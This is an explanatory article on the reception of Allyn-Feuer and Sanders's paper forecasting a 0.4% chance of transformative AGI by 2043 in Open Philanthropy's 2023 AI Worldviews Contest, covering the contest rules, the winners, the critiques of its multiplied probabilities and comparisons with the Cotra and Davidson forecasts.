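# How "Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely" was received in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest and after

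## The contest, the paper and the result

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is a 114-page forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human tasks. The authors estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 such AI will be doing nearly all human work at human cost or less. They wrote the paper for the AI Worldviews Contest, a 2023 essay competition in which Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, sought challenges to its own views on AI.

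The paper was one of 135 submissions and did not win a prize. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six other entries as winners, and Open Philanthropy's grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), lists the same six. No judge is known to have commented publicly on the paper, so the reason it did not win is unknown.

### The contest and its rules

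In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that challenged its assumptions about AI. After FTX collapsed, Schukraft (2022) wrote on 21 November, in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, that this competition would probably not go ahead and that Open Philanthropy would run its own, partly so that people who had already put time into entries would not lose the work. The new contest would have the same purpose but less money, different judges and a different test for winning. It took the year 2043 from the Future Fund, which had used it as the benchmark date for its own question. On 12 March 2023 Sanders asked under the post when the "early 2023" launch would be, and another reader told him that the announcement had gone up two days before.

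Entrants had from 9 March to 31 May 2023 to enter. The prizes totalled $225,000: two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. Open Philanthropy (2023) told entrants to answer one of two questions. The first was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The second was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI system, given that AGI arrives by 2070.

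The definition of AGI in the first question matters a lot. Open Philanthropy meant something like AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a human costs, or less. Under that wording, a machine that could match a person at every task would not qualify if it cost thousands of dollars an hour to run. Open Philanthropy loosened this somewhat by acknowledging that AGI is hard to define, explaining that its real interest was the possible threat to humanity's existence, and inviting essays on related concepts too.

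The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff, whose own answers ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. After a screening round, they were to choose at least 24 finalists and then pick the six winners from among them. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), each essay gets two scores from 0 to 10. The first, worth 67% of the total, is for considerations that change a judge's beliefs about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it would be. The second, worth 33%, is for clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs.

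So a prize measured how far an essay moved one particular group of people, not whether it was right. The philosopher David Thorstad complained about this in the comments on the launch post, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). He thought Open Philanthropy's views on AI were strong and niche, and that a broader panel would have more credibility and a better chance of finding the truth. Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink and that the organisers had considered outside judges. He said they decided against it because the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which an outsider would struggle to represent.

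Open Philanthropy set no word limit, but it expected essays over 5,000 words to be harder to engage with, and it warned in the official rules that longer essays might get fewer points. When an entrant asked whether to combine his ideas or split them up, Schukraft told him that, all else equal, he would rather have three entries of 5,000 words than one of 15,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote far more than 5,000 words. They also told the judges outright that the panel's estimates were wrong, and conceded that this "may be a poor way to win an essay contest". Nobody outside the panel can tell whether either choice hurt their chances.

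### What Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claimed

The authors called the contest's standard "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from weaker things also called AGI. They read the question strictly, requiring that the systems already exist and be in use on a large scale by 2043. They took "roughly human cost" to mean at most $25 an hour, including computation, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. That ceiling is fairly generous, since they estimated that 90% of the world's workers earn less. Still, many astonishing technologies would fall short of the standard, including self-driving vehicles that automate every driving job, or an AI as intelligent as a person that writes best-sellers and advises governments but needs outsized computing resources.

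They then listed ten steps that must all succeed and gave each a conditional probability, meaning its chance of success if the earlier steps have succeeded. Five of the steps involve avoiding "derailments", their term for events such as wars or pandemics that would delay transformative AGI past 2043. The table also has their figures for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
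| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
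| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All ten together | 0.4% | 41% |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from comparing computers with brains. The authors estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of about 100 at most within 15 years. The 16% also accounts for their uncertainty about whether AGI would need far less computation than a brain or far more.

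Most of the reduction to 0.4% comes from the first five steps, the technical and industrial ones, which multiply to about 1.1%. The paper gives a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments, which cuts the total by a bit more than half. A reader who thinks the fears about Taiwan or regulation are overblown can remove all five derailments and still get only about 1%. Treating the $25 step as certain, with everything else unchanged, raises the estimate to 2.5%.

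Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ran similar checks and invited readers to put in their own numbers. To get just above 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, they had to double every software and hardware probability (capped at 100%) and also assume that neither people nor AI would choose to slow things down. They concluded that most of the judges' range was "essentially unsupportable within this framework". That conclusion depends on the framework, which many readers rejected because they thought multiplying a long string of guesses gives a low answer on almost any subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and answered it partly with the 2100 column. The same method gives 41% for 2100, so in their view the low figure for 2043 comes from the short deadline, not from general pessimism about AI.

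Both authors worked in AI. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan and was director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Sanders wrote his doctoral thesis in applied physics at Stanford on technologies that might outdo the silicon transistor, then consulted for semiconductor companies. By 2023 he was a research engineer at OpenAI, whose stated aim is to build AGI. He said that nothing in the paper reflected OpenAI's beliefs or non-public information. He had also won prizes in forecasting competitions, including a top prize in a technology tournament called SciCast. He finished 15th of about 10,000 sign-ups there, though he noted that many were inactive.

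### The other entries and the winners

The paper drew more comments than any other entry on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page (2023), which lists the entries posted to that site. It has 92 comments and 98 points from readers' votes. Only Geoffrey Miller's essay, which predicted that a moral backlash would slow AI down, has more points, and it did not win either.

Another losing entry, posted by srhoades10, also estimated the chance of AGI by 2043. It started from a weighted average of four earlier estimates by people connected with Open Philanthropy, which came to 24.8%. srhoades10 then adjusted for what AI could not yet do and for economic forces such as the supply of cheap labour abroad, and reached a median of 13.86%, with a low case of 6.98% and a high case of 20.67%. The median is a little over half the starting average, but still some 35 times the figure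 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached. Another entrant, Marius Hobbhahn, argued instead for earlier dates.

Schukraft announced the winners on 29 September 2023:

- **First prizes ($50,000 each):** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for *AGI and the EMH*, on what interest rates imply about the arrival of AGI; and Quintin Pope for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, against the idea that AI abilities will leap as human abilities once did.
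- **Second prizes ($37,500 each):** David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*, on AI that behaves well in training while it has other goals; and Zach Freitas-Groff for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which estimates the risk from classes of comparable events.
- **Third prizes ($25,000 each):** Michael Cohen for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, on AI that learns by copying people; and Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, on how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of catastrophe.

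### The winning argument from interest rates

Only one of the six was about timelines, that is, forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had first posted it in January 2023. Their argument starts from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, g is the expected growth rate, and σ is how much people care about keeping their consumption even over time. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich soon (high g) or kill everyone soon (high ρ). Less saving makes borrowing more expensive, so long-term real rates should be high if investors expect either outcome. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022,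 the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%.

The authors concluded that either investors are right and transformative AI is a long way off, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can make money by betting that interest rates will rise. They leaned towards the first because of the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title), which holds that prices already reflect all public information.

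Chow and colleagues built a simple model in which the 30-year real rate is 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. A 45% chance by 2043 adds about three percentage points, a 20% chance adds 1.1 and a 10% chance adds only half a point. But the model's rate was already 1.2 points above the actual one, which the authors attributed to the model's simplicity. The argument is therefore some evidence against the top of the judges' range but very little against the bottom, and it cannot distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.4% chance.

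Several readers were baffled that the entry took a first prize. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal months earlier and said he still stood by it almost verbatim. Daniel Eth could not see what the judges had learned, since he thought it was obvious without looking at interest rates that investors were not expecting AGI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until it is useless, because by then the investor is either dead or too rich to care. A shrewd investor who expects AGI soon would just spend more now, and one person's extra spending hardly affects the price of government bonds.

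Sanders defended the entry that had beaten his own. In the comments under Schukraft's announcement, he wrote that "refuted" was too strong a word. He argued that either transformative AGI is not coming soon or a lot of people with a lot of money at stake are wrong, and that although they might well be wrong, their view is still some evidence. He had his own reason to defend this argument from interest rates, since an appendix to his paper with Allyn-Feuer also makes it, then extends it to people with inside knowledge. The appendix uses the example of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which had reportedly raised money in early 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer reasoned that if transformative AGI is worth $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic has a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, the company should have been worth $10 trillion. They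 took that gap as a sign that Anthropic's own investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. They called the evidence from public markets weak, and noted how badly investors had foreseen the effects of computers and the internet.

Later work has cast doubt on the direction of the effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases that forecasters treated as good news for AI progress. The simple equation predicts the opposite, unless good news about AI makes people expect less growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do seem to take transformative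 AI seriously, but that their data could not settle why yields fell. One possible explanation is that the gains go to wealthy households, who save much of them. The economist Caleb Maresca has a related model, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If something like that is right, the argument in both the winning entry and the losing one that low rates in 2023 suggested a long wait was always weak.

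### The tournament award and the reactions

The same announcement included a $75,000 award, made outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk from various threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", which is higher praise than he gave any of the six contest winners. The award was also larger than any of their prizes. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, though in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

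Sanders listed among his forecasting results winnings of about $4,200 from a 2022 "Hybrid Persuasion-Forecasting Tournament" on existential risks, which appears to be the same event under an earlier name. He and Allyn-Feuer had also estimated the risk of derailment by pandemic using one of the tournament's median forecasts, a 3% chance by 2050 of an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity.

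He congratulated the winners but was surprised that five of the six essays were about the risks from AI. He had assumed there would be three winners on each question, then reread the rules and found that nobody had promised this. He thought it was a bit disappointing for everyone who had written about timelines, and he would have liked to know beforehand if the judges cared more about safety. He was also surprised by the prize for Bates, whose way of averaging survey answers looked to him like sleight of hand. Bates's entry built its forecast from a chain of stages, and on rereading he softened and agreed with the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla that the bigger mistake was to treat those stages as independent.

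Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and had liked some of them for arguing crisply for conclusions the judges rejected. He could easily imagine another reasonable panel picking other winners. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, he answered that the organisation had no single view, and that even for the staff who served as judges he would not read the winning entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". This was odd, since two-thirds of the score was for changing a judge's beliefs. Mowshowitz complained that with caveats like these nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected. Readers had even less information about the entries that did not win.

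## The dispute over multiplying ten probabilities

Readers of the EA Forum debated the paper at length, and Sanders answered many of them. The readers accepted that the ten probabilities multiply to 0.4% but disputed whether anyone should multiply them.

### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted in their executive summary that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They looked for two mistakes that would make theirs unfair: leaving out other routes to the same result, and estimating a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

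The rule behind the method is a basic law of probability. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probability that several events all happen always equals the product of their probabilities, provided each is conditional on the earlier events having happened. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier events have already happened. Suppose a project has five steps, and it is equally likely that all of them are easy (a 90% chance of success each) or that all of them are hard (30% each). Before work starts, each step has a 60% chance of success, and multiplying the five chances gives about 8%. The chance of finishing is actually about 30%. A team that has completed four steps almost certainly has an easy project, so its chance on the fifth is about 89%, not 60%.

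"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a famous example of failing to condition each probability on success in the earlier steps. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has better than even odds of surviving the sixth.

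Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both mistakes. They said their steps were generic enough to cover any kind of algorithm, and that their only strong technical commitment was that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips powered by electricity and made in expensive factories. They also said that many of their estimates would have been quite different if they hadn't assumed a world on track for AGI. They expected people in such a world to build chip factories and power plants much faster, and natural pandemics to be less of a threat. But they also expected more regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so some of the adjustments lower the overall probability.

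Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought their low total came from modesty, because they were not certain of any single step. An appendix, "Why 0.4% may be less confident than it seems", compares the forecast to a bet on a weighted 20-sided die. Someone who doesn't know how the die is weighted should start at about 5% for any given face, not 50%. They listed 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI and two ways to reach it, which gives a starting guess of 9%. In one of the 20, thieves steal the algorithms, so nobody wants to pay for giant training runs. In another, everyone decides to wait for cheap DNA computers. They conceded that if they had listed two failures and 20 successes, they could have argued for 91%. The appendix is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a forecast near 50% is automatically humble, but it is no evidence for 0.4%, which is less than a twentieth of their starting guess.

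### The multiple-stage fallacy

One commenter called the paper "really impressive" but said its central argument probably suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this fallacy, a forecaster lists the stages on the way to some outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky objected that this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that go on to happen. He thought people often overlook alternatives, so some of the stages they list aren't necessary.

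Another commenter thought it premature to call this a fallacy, since Yudkowsky had based the claim on two examples. Businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by estimating each step, and the commenter said this works better than guessing the overall rate. That's a reasonable defence of multiplication in general. But a business can usually count how many people completed each step in the past, and there are no past cases of AGI development to provide similar data.

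A reader with the username Prometheus pointed out that the list of possible delays could be extended, for example with the breakdown of American democracy or AIs hacking the power grid, and that enough additions would bring the overall probability close to zero. He would have preferred one estimate for everything that might slow progress. Another reader also wanted to combine the delays, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War look like a single causal chain. Sanders thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century had been fairly independent. He added that neither a model with one parameter nor a model with 1,000 would convince anybody.

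Several readers objected that the steps were not independent, and one said that only independent probabilities can be multiplied. That claim is wrong, because the rule above also works for dependent events. Sanders agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" and said this was why the estimate for chips and power was as high as 46%. He would have put it much lower without assuming success on the earlier steps.

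The amount of correlation still matters a lot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders told readers who thought that some steps would succeed or fail together to keep the least likely of them and set the others to 100%. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots were aspects of one trend, which would also boost chip and power production and be boosted by it. If Ngo is right, following that instruction leaves only the 16% for running costs out of the five technical steps. Multiplied by the 38% chance of avoiding derailment, that gives 6%. Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but it raises the answer fifteenfold without making any step more likely on its own.

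The charge of fallacy doesn't weaken the argument by itself, because it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Ngo made the charge too, but he also looked for particular errors, and Sanders thanked him for not just "hand-waving" about it.

Sanders had less patience with readers who wanted error bars on the 0.4%. One suggested, half joking, a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 50%. Sanders replied that a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether something will happen, and that he didn't see what a second layer of uncertainty would add. Another commenter answered that the second layer helps people decide whether more research is worth the effort. That is true, but it only asks for more information about the 0.4% and doesn't show that the figure is too low.

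### Steps that can make up for one another

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that the estimation strategy looked "crazy" to him and that he did not understand what several of the ten numbers were probabilities of.

His main point was that progress in one area can make up for a lack of it in another. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average by multiplying the chances that each quantity is above its own. Each of those chances is 50%, so multiplying them gives about 3%. The right answer is 50%, because a high value for one quantity can cancel out a low value for another.

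Christiano thought AI was like this. Better algorithms need fewer chips. A very capable AI could use existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. So robots and chips have no fixed standard to meet, and a forecaster who sets one for each will leave out the cases in which one area falls short and another more than makes up for it.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had dealt with this by multiplying conditional probabilities. Christiano said that didn't help, and he was right. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct chance that every step succeeds, but that is lower than the chance of transformative AGI if the world can get there without every step succeeding.

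How much this damages the 0.4% estimate depends on how many trade-offs the paper's steps already include, and they include some. The chip estimate is an average over cases ranging from about 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to about a billion, which would be nearly impossible, so it already allows for clever software making the chip step easier. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after reading further and seeing that the paper considers AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

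The step about learning faster than humans, with its 40% estimate, is harder to defend. Christiano asked why learning time should be an obstacle, given that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and the forecast covers twenty. AI developers can also run thousands of copies of a system at once and pool what they learn. Sanders agreed that learning time would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said it would be if AGI arrived in, say, 2038, leaving only a few years for training. He thought many skills need slow and expensive practice in the real world. A program can play itself at Go millions of times overnight, but a self-driving car has to practise in real traffic. He also struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children in parallel.

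Those are decent reasons to expect some delay, but they also show that the step is necessary only if the algorithms arrive late. The paper drops the step from its forecast for 2100 because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have time to learn slowly. A breakthrough early enough before 2043 would also leave that time, so 40% is a fair estimate only if it already averages over early and late arrivals.

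Sanders asked Christiano, as he asked many critics, to supply his own ten probabilities. Christiano said he couldn't, because he didn't know what the events were. The third step, AGI for under $25 an hour, seemed to him to imply the conclusion on its own. The paper's invitation to readers to put in their own numbers is a good way to settle disagreements about how likely a step is, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the list of steps is wrong.

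Christiano said that evidence of the method working in practice would count for more than his doubts, and he asked about Sanders's forecasting record. Sanders told him not to put too much weight on it. Sanders had done well in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament, but its questions were mostly about developments months or years away, such as the efficiency of solar cells and whether Amazon would offer drone delivery. Success there is evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that multiplying ten estimates gives a reliable forecast over twenty years.

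### War, depression and a world close to AGI

Other readers accepted the structure but argued that the paper's estimates did not follow it. Each derailment estimate is supposed to describe a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI, which might look very different from the world of 2023.

War was the main example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a 40% chance on a severe war by 2042 in such a world, and a 75% chance on that war delaying transformative AGI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment. Most of the 40% comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips in 2019. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from other people's forecasts, including one from a group of skilled forecasters who gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict within five years, equivalent to 36% over fifteen. They raised their own estimate because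 they thought a country about to automate its economy would frighten its rivals into attacking.

Ngo, who said he had only skimmed the paper, pointed out that the preceding step, the fifth, already requires the world to have massively expanded chip production, which would probably make Taiwan much less important. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said that their figure might be too high because they were too anchored to where factories were in 2023.

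Sanders did not change his view when another commenter asked why losing TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, should matter so much when Samsung was only about a generation behind. He said it would cause a delay of a few years, since engineers would have to adapt their designs to another company's factories and that company would have to build more of them. He added that by 2035 the chip designer Nvidia might also be using all of Samsung's spare capacity. He expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline.

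Ngo thought this timing caused a further problem. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of all happening by 2043, then in the rare worlds where they do, they probably finish just before the deadline. That leaves hardly any time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards, so a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high. Sanders clarified that the derailments come earlier. The first five numbers give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world otherwise on track. This version is consistent, but it doesn't quite match the paper, which often justified the risk of war or engineered disease by assuming that AGI already existed.

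The authors described their depression estimate as conditional on a world heading for transformative AGI, but it is just the historical rate. They counted one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance over 20 years, and assumed that half of such depressions would cause enough delay. Erich Grunewald, a commenter, thought depressions should be much rarer in a world where AI already did a good share of the work. He also found no sign that past financial crises had slowed AI research, and suggested that one in ten depressions would cause a serious delay, rather than half.

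Sanders agreed that a world with cheap AGI would be wildly different, but said he could not assume that AGI would speed up the building of the computers it needed to exist. He could only assume help from its predecessors. Grunewald answered that in a world on course for transformative AGI by 2043, those predecessors should already be very capable by 2030 or 2035.

The critics made the stronger arguments in this exchange, but these disagreements about inputs barely change the final estimate. Setting the depression step to 100% raises the estimate from 0.4% to 0.42%, and removing the war step instead raises it to 0.57%.

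### The rerailment calculation

Ngo then made a much more important point, that the paper has five steps for events that could derail progress toward transformative AGI and none for events that could restore it. Grunewald had made a similar complaint about Taiwan, saying an invasion had perhaps a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

Ngo called such events "rerailments" and suggested three:

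- an international race to build AGI, like the space race
- an AGI that is superintelligent but expensive, and good enough at science to supply the missing breakthroughs
- an economic boom that floods the field with investment

He gave each a 5% chance in a world that was otherwise going to miss the deadline. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The five technical steps multiply to 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46, or about 1%. That is the chance of being on track, which leaves a 99% chance of being off track.
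2. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 38%.
3. The chance that at least one of the three rerailments happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.
4. The total is 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38. Ngo got 14.2% from these rounded figures, and the unrounded ones give 14.5%.

This is about 36 times the paper's answer, and nearly all of it comes from worlds to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assigned zero probability. If each rerailment has only a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%.

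The 5% figures are invented, and Ngo raised the obvious objection himself. If transformative AGI by 2043 is as hard as the authors think, then the worlds on track for it are only just on track, and derailing them would be much easier than rerailing worlds that may miss by decades. His calculation is also generous in assuming that no rerailed world is derailed again. If those worlds face the same 38% chance of avoiding derailment, the total falls to 5.7%, or to 1.5% if each rerailment is given a 1% chance, which is still above the 1% in the paper's title.

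Sanders accepted the point. He said that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly assigned any probability to these scenarios, that doing so led to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so". His answer is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have left out no other routes. This objection and Christiano's weaken the 0.4% estimate most, because both identify ways of reaching transformative AGI that the multiplication leaves out, though neither shows that the true figure is high. Ngo said that he didn't care much about the difference between 1% and 3%, only about the difference between 3%, 30% and 60%, which he thought depended mostly on the five technical steps.

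### Whether the contest set the right bar

Some readers thought the paper addressed the wrong question. Open Philanthropy had said that its real interest was the threat to humanity's existence, and an AI could be dangerous long before it was cheap enough to replace a cleaner. One commenter argued that an expensive superhuman AGI should therefore count. He kept the paper's other estimates and got 4% by removing the cost and robot steps, then 9% by also removing chip and power production. The second figure nearly reaches the bottom of the judges' range. Another reader said robots hardly mattered, because an AGI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders agreed that an AGI could have great influence that way, but thought it would be silly to say that AI had automated all human work if the chief executive was an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work.

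Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had explained their strict reading by dividing the ways AGI might destroy humanity into two groups. In the first, a superintelligence does something extraordinary once, such as designing a lethal virus, and they agreed that neither its hourly cost nor its usefulness at other jobs would matter. In the second, huge numbers of AIs gradually take over ordinary work. They assumed the judges were worried about the second group, since otherwise a definition based on cost and economic tasks would make little sense.

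This is a fair reading of the definition, and someone who rejects the bar hasn't shown that 0.4% is wrong for the question the authors answered. Sanders said the authors would have given higher odds for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world economy. He thought AGI of some kind by 2043 was "much, much" likelier than transformative AGI, though he gave no number. He guessed about 3% for transformative AGI by 2053. Christiano, who preferred to forecast AI's economic impact, suspected that some of the paper's estimates really meant that there would always be some task AI couldn't do. He acknowledged that this might be Open Philanthropy's fault for asking about AGI.

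The bar does become a problem in the paper's conclusion, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew a conclusion about safety from their forecast. They wrote that they were fairly certain the fundamental problems of AI alignment and existential risk would not become pressing within twenty years, and that "we have time for this critical work to proceed". Their 0.4% forecast can't support that claim because it doesn't measure the chance that someone builds an expensive superintelligence, and by their own account a single act by one could be enough to destroy humanity.

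## Beside the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson

Two earlier forecasts by Open Philanthropy researchers put AGI much closer than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. Ajeya Cotra released a draft report on "biological anchors" in 2020. Tom Davidson built on it in 2023 with a model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it. His model's median date was 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by that year at 1 in 250.

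Neither report was a contest entry. In the comments under the winners' announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman named both as excellent work on timelines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had written in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative, "with some caveats".

### How the two forecasts work

Cotra assumed that computing power is the main limit on AI progress, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. She measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic piece of arithmetic. Her method goes roughly like this:

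1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will bring that number down.
3. Estimate how fast computing will get cheaper.
4. Estimate how much a developer will pay for one training run.
5. Find the year in which developers can afford as many FLOP as they need.

Nobody knows the answer to the first step, so Cotra based her guesses on biology. Her anchors range from the computation that one human brain does in a lifetime to the computation that all animals' nervous systems have done throughout evolution. The anchors in between are based on training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain, which needs far more computation if the AI must learn from tasks that take years rather than seconds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that the estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Cotra took a weighted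 average, with 90% of the weight on the anchors and 10% on the possibility that all of them were far too low.

This gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she shortened her own median to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030.

Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI helps design chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and better AI arrives sooner and does more of the design work. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

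### Three different events

The three forecasts are not about the same thing.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution | Median about 2050, revised to 2040 in 2022 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all work, including physical work, at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043, 41% by 2100 |

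The event Cotra forecasts is also very demanding. The AI has to be able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. But it doesn't have to do every job, and the AI in Davidson's forecast doesn't need a body.

These definitions account for only part of the gap. Dropping the robot step, which Davidson's event clearly doesn't require, raises the paper's estimate from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Also dropping the cost ceiling and the growth in chips and power raises it to 9%, by one commenter's calculation. Davidson's median implies 50%, which is more than five times as high even after this generous conversion.

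The conversion is generous because it removes the cost step, even though AI that can do all cognitive work still has to run on a computer somebody can afford. Removing that step accounts for most of the jump to 9%, and the forecasters disagree about computing costs whichever event they are predicting.

### How much computing a brain does

Cotra estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, she reasoned that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and that each fires about once a second, and she counted each firing as one FLOP. In several calculations she added a safety margin and used 10¹⁶. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reviewed a report by Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, and summarised its four methods as giving estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

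Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 10²⁰ to 10²¹ by making two corrections to the lower figures:

- **Complexity, about 1,000 times more.** Real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate the signals of a single neuron of the commonest kind in the human brain.
- **Frequency, about 100 times more.** A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they thought that the moments when it stays silent count as computation too. They compared counting only the firings to estimating the size of a computer file by counting its 1s.

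Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an H100, Nvidia's top AI chip in 2023, delivers about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and might rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale. By Cotra's figures, matching a human brain's computing therefore cost between $2.50 and $25 an hour in 2023, which already meets the paper's ceiling. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures, it cost 100,000 times as much, between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

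Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much closer to Cotra on training. They thought her lowest anchor, one human lifetime, was probably the right one, because people learn their jobs within a lifetime. Even with their higher estimate of the brain's computation, they estimated that training would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, in the lower middle of her range. But their 16% depends on the cost of running an AI, whereas her date depends on the cost of training one.

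#### Where the 16% comes from

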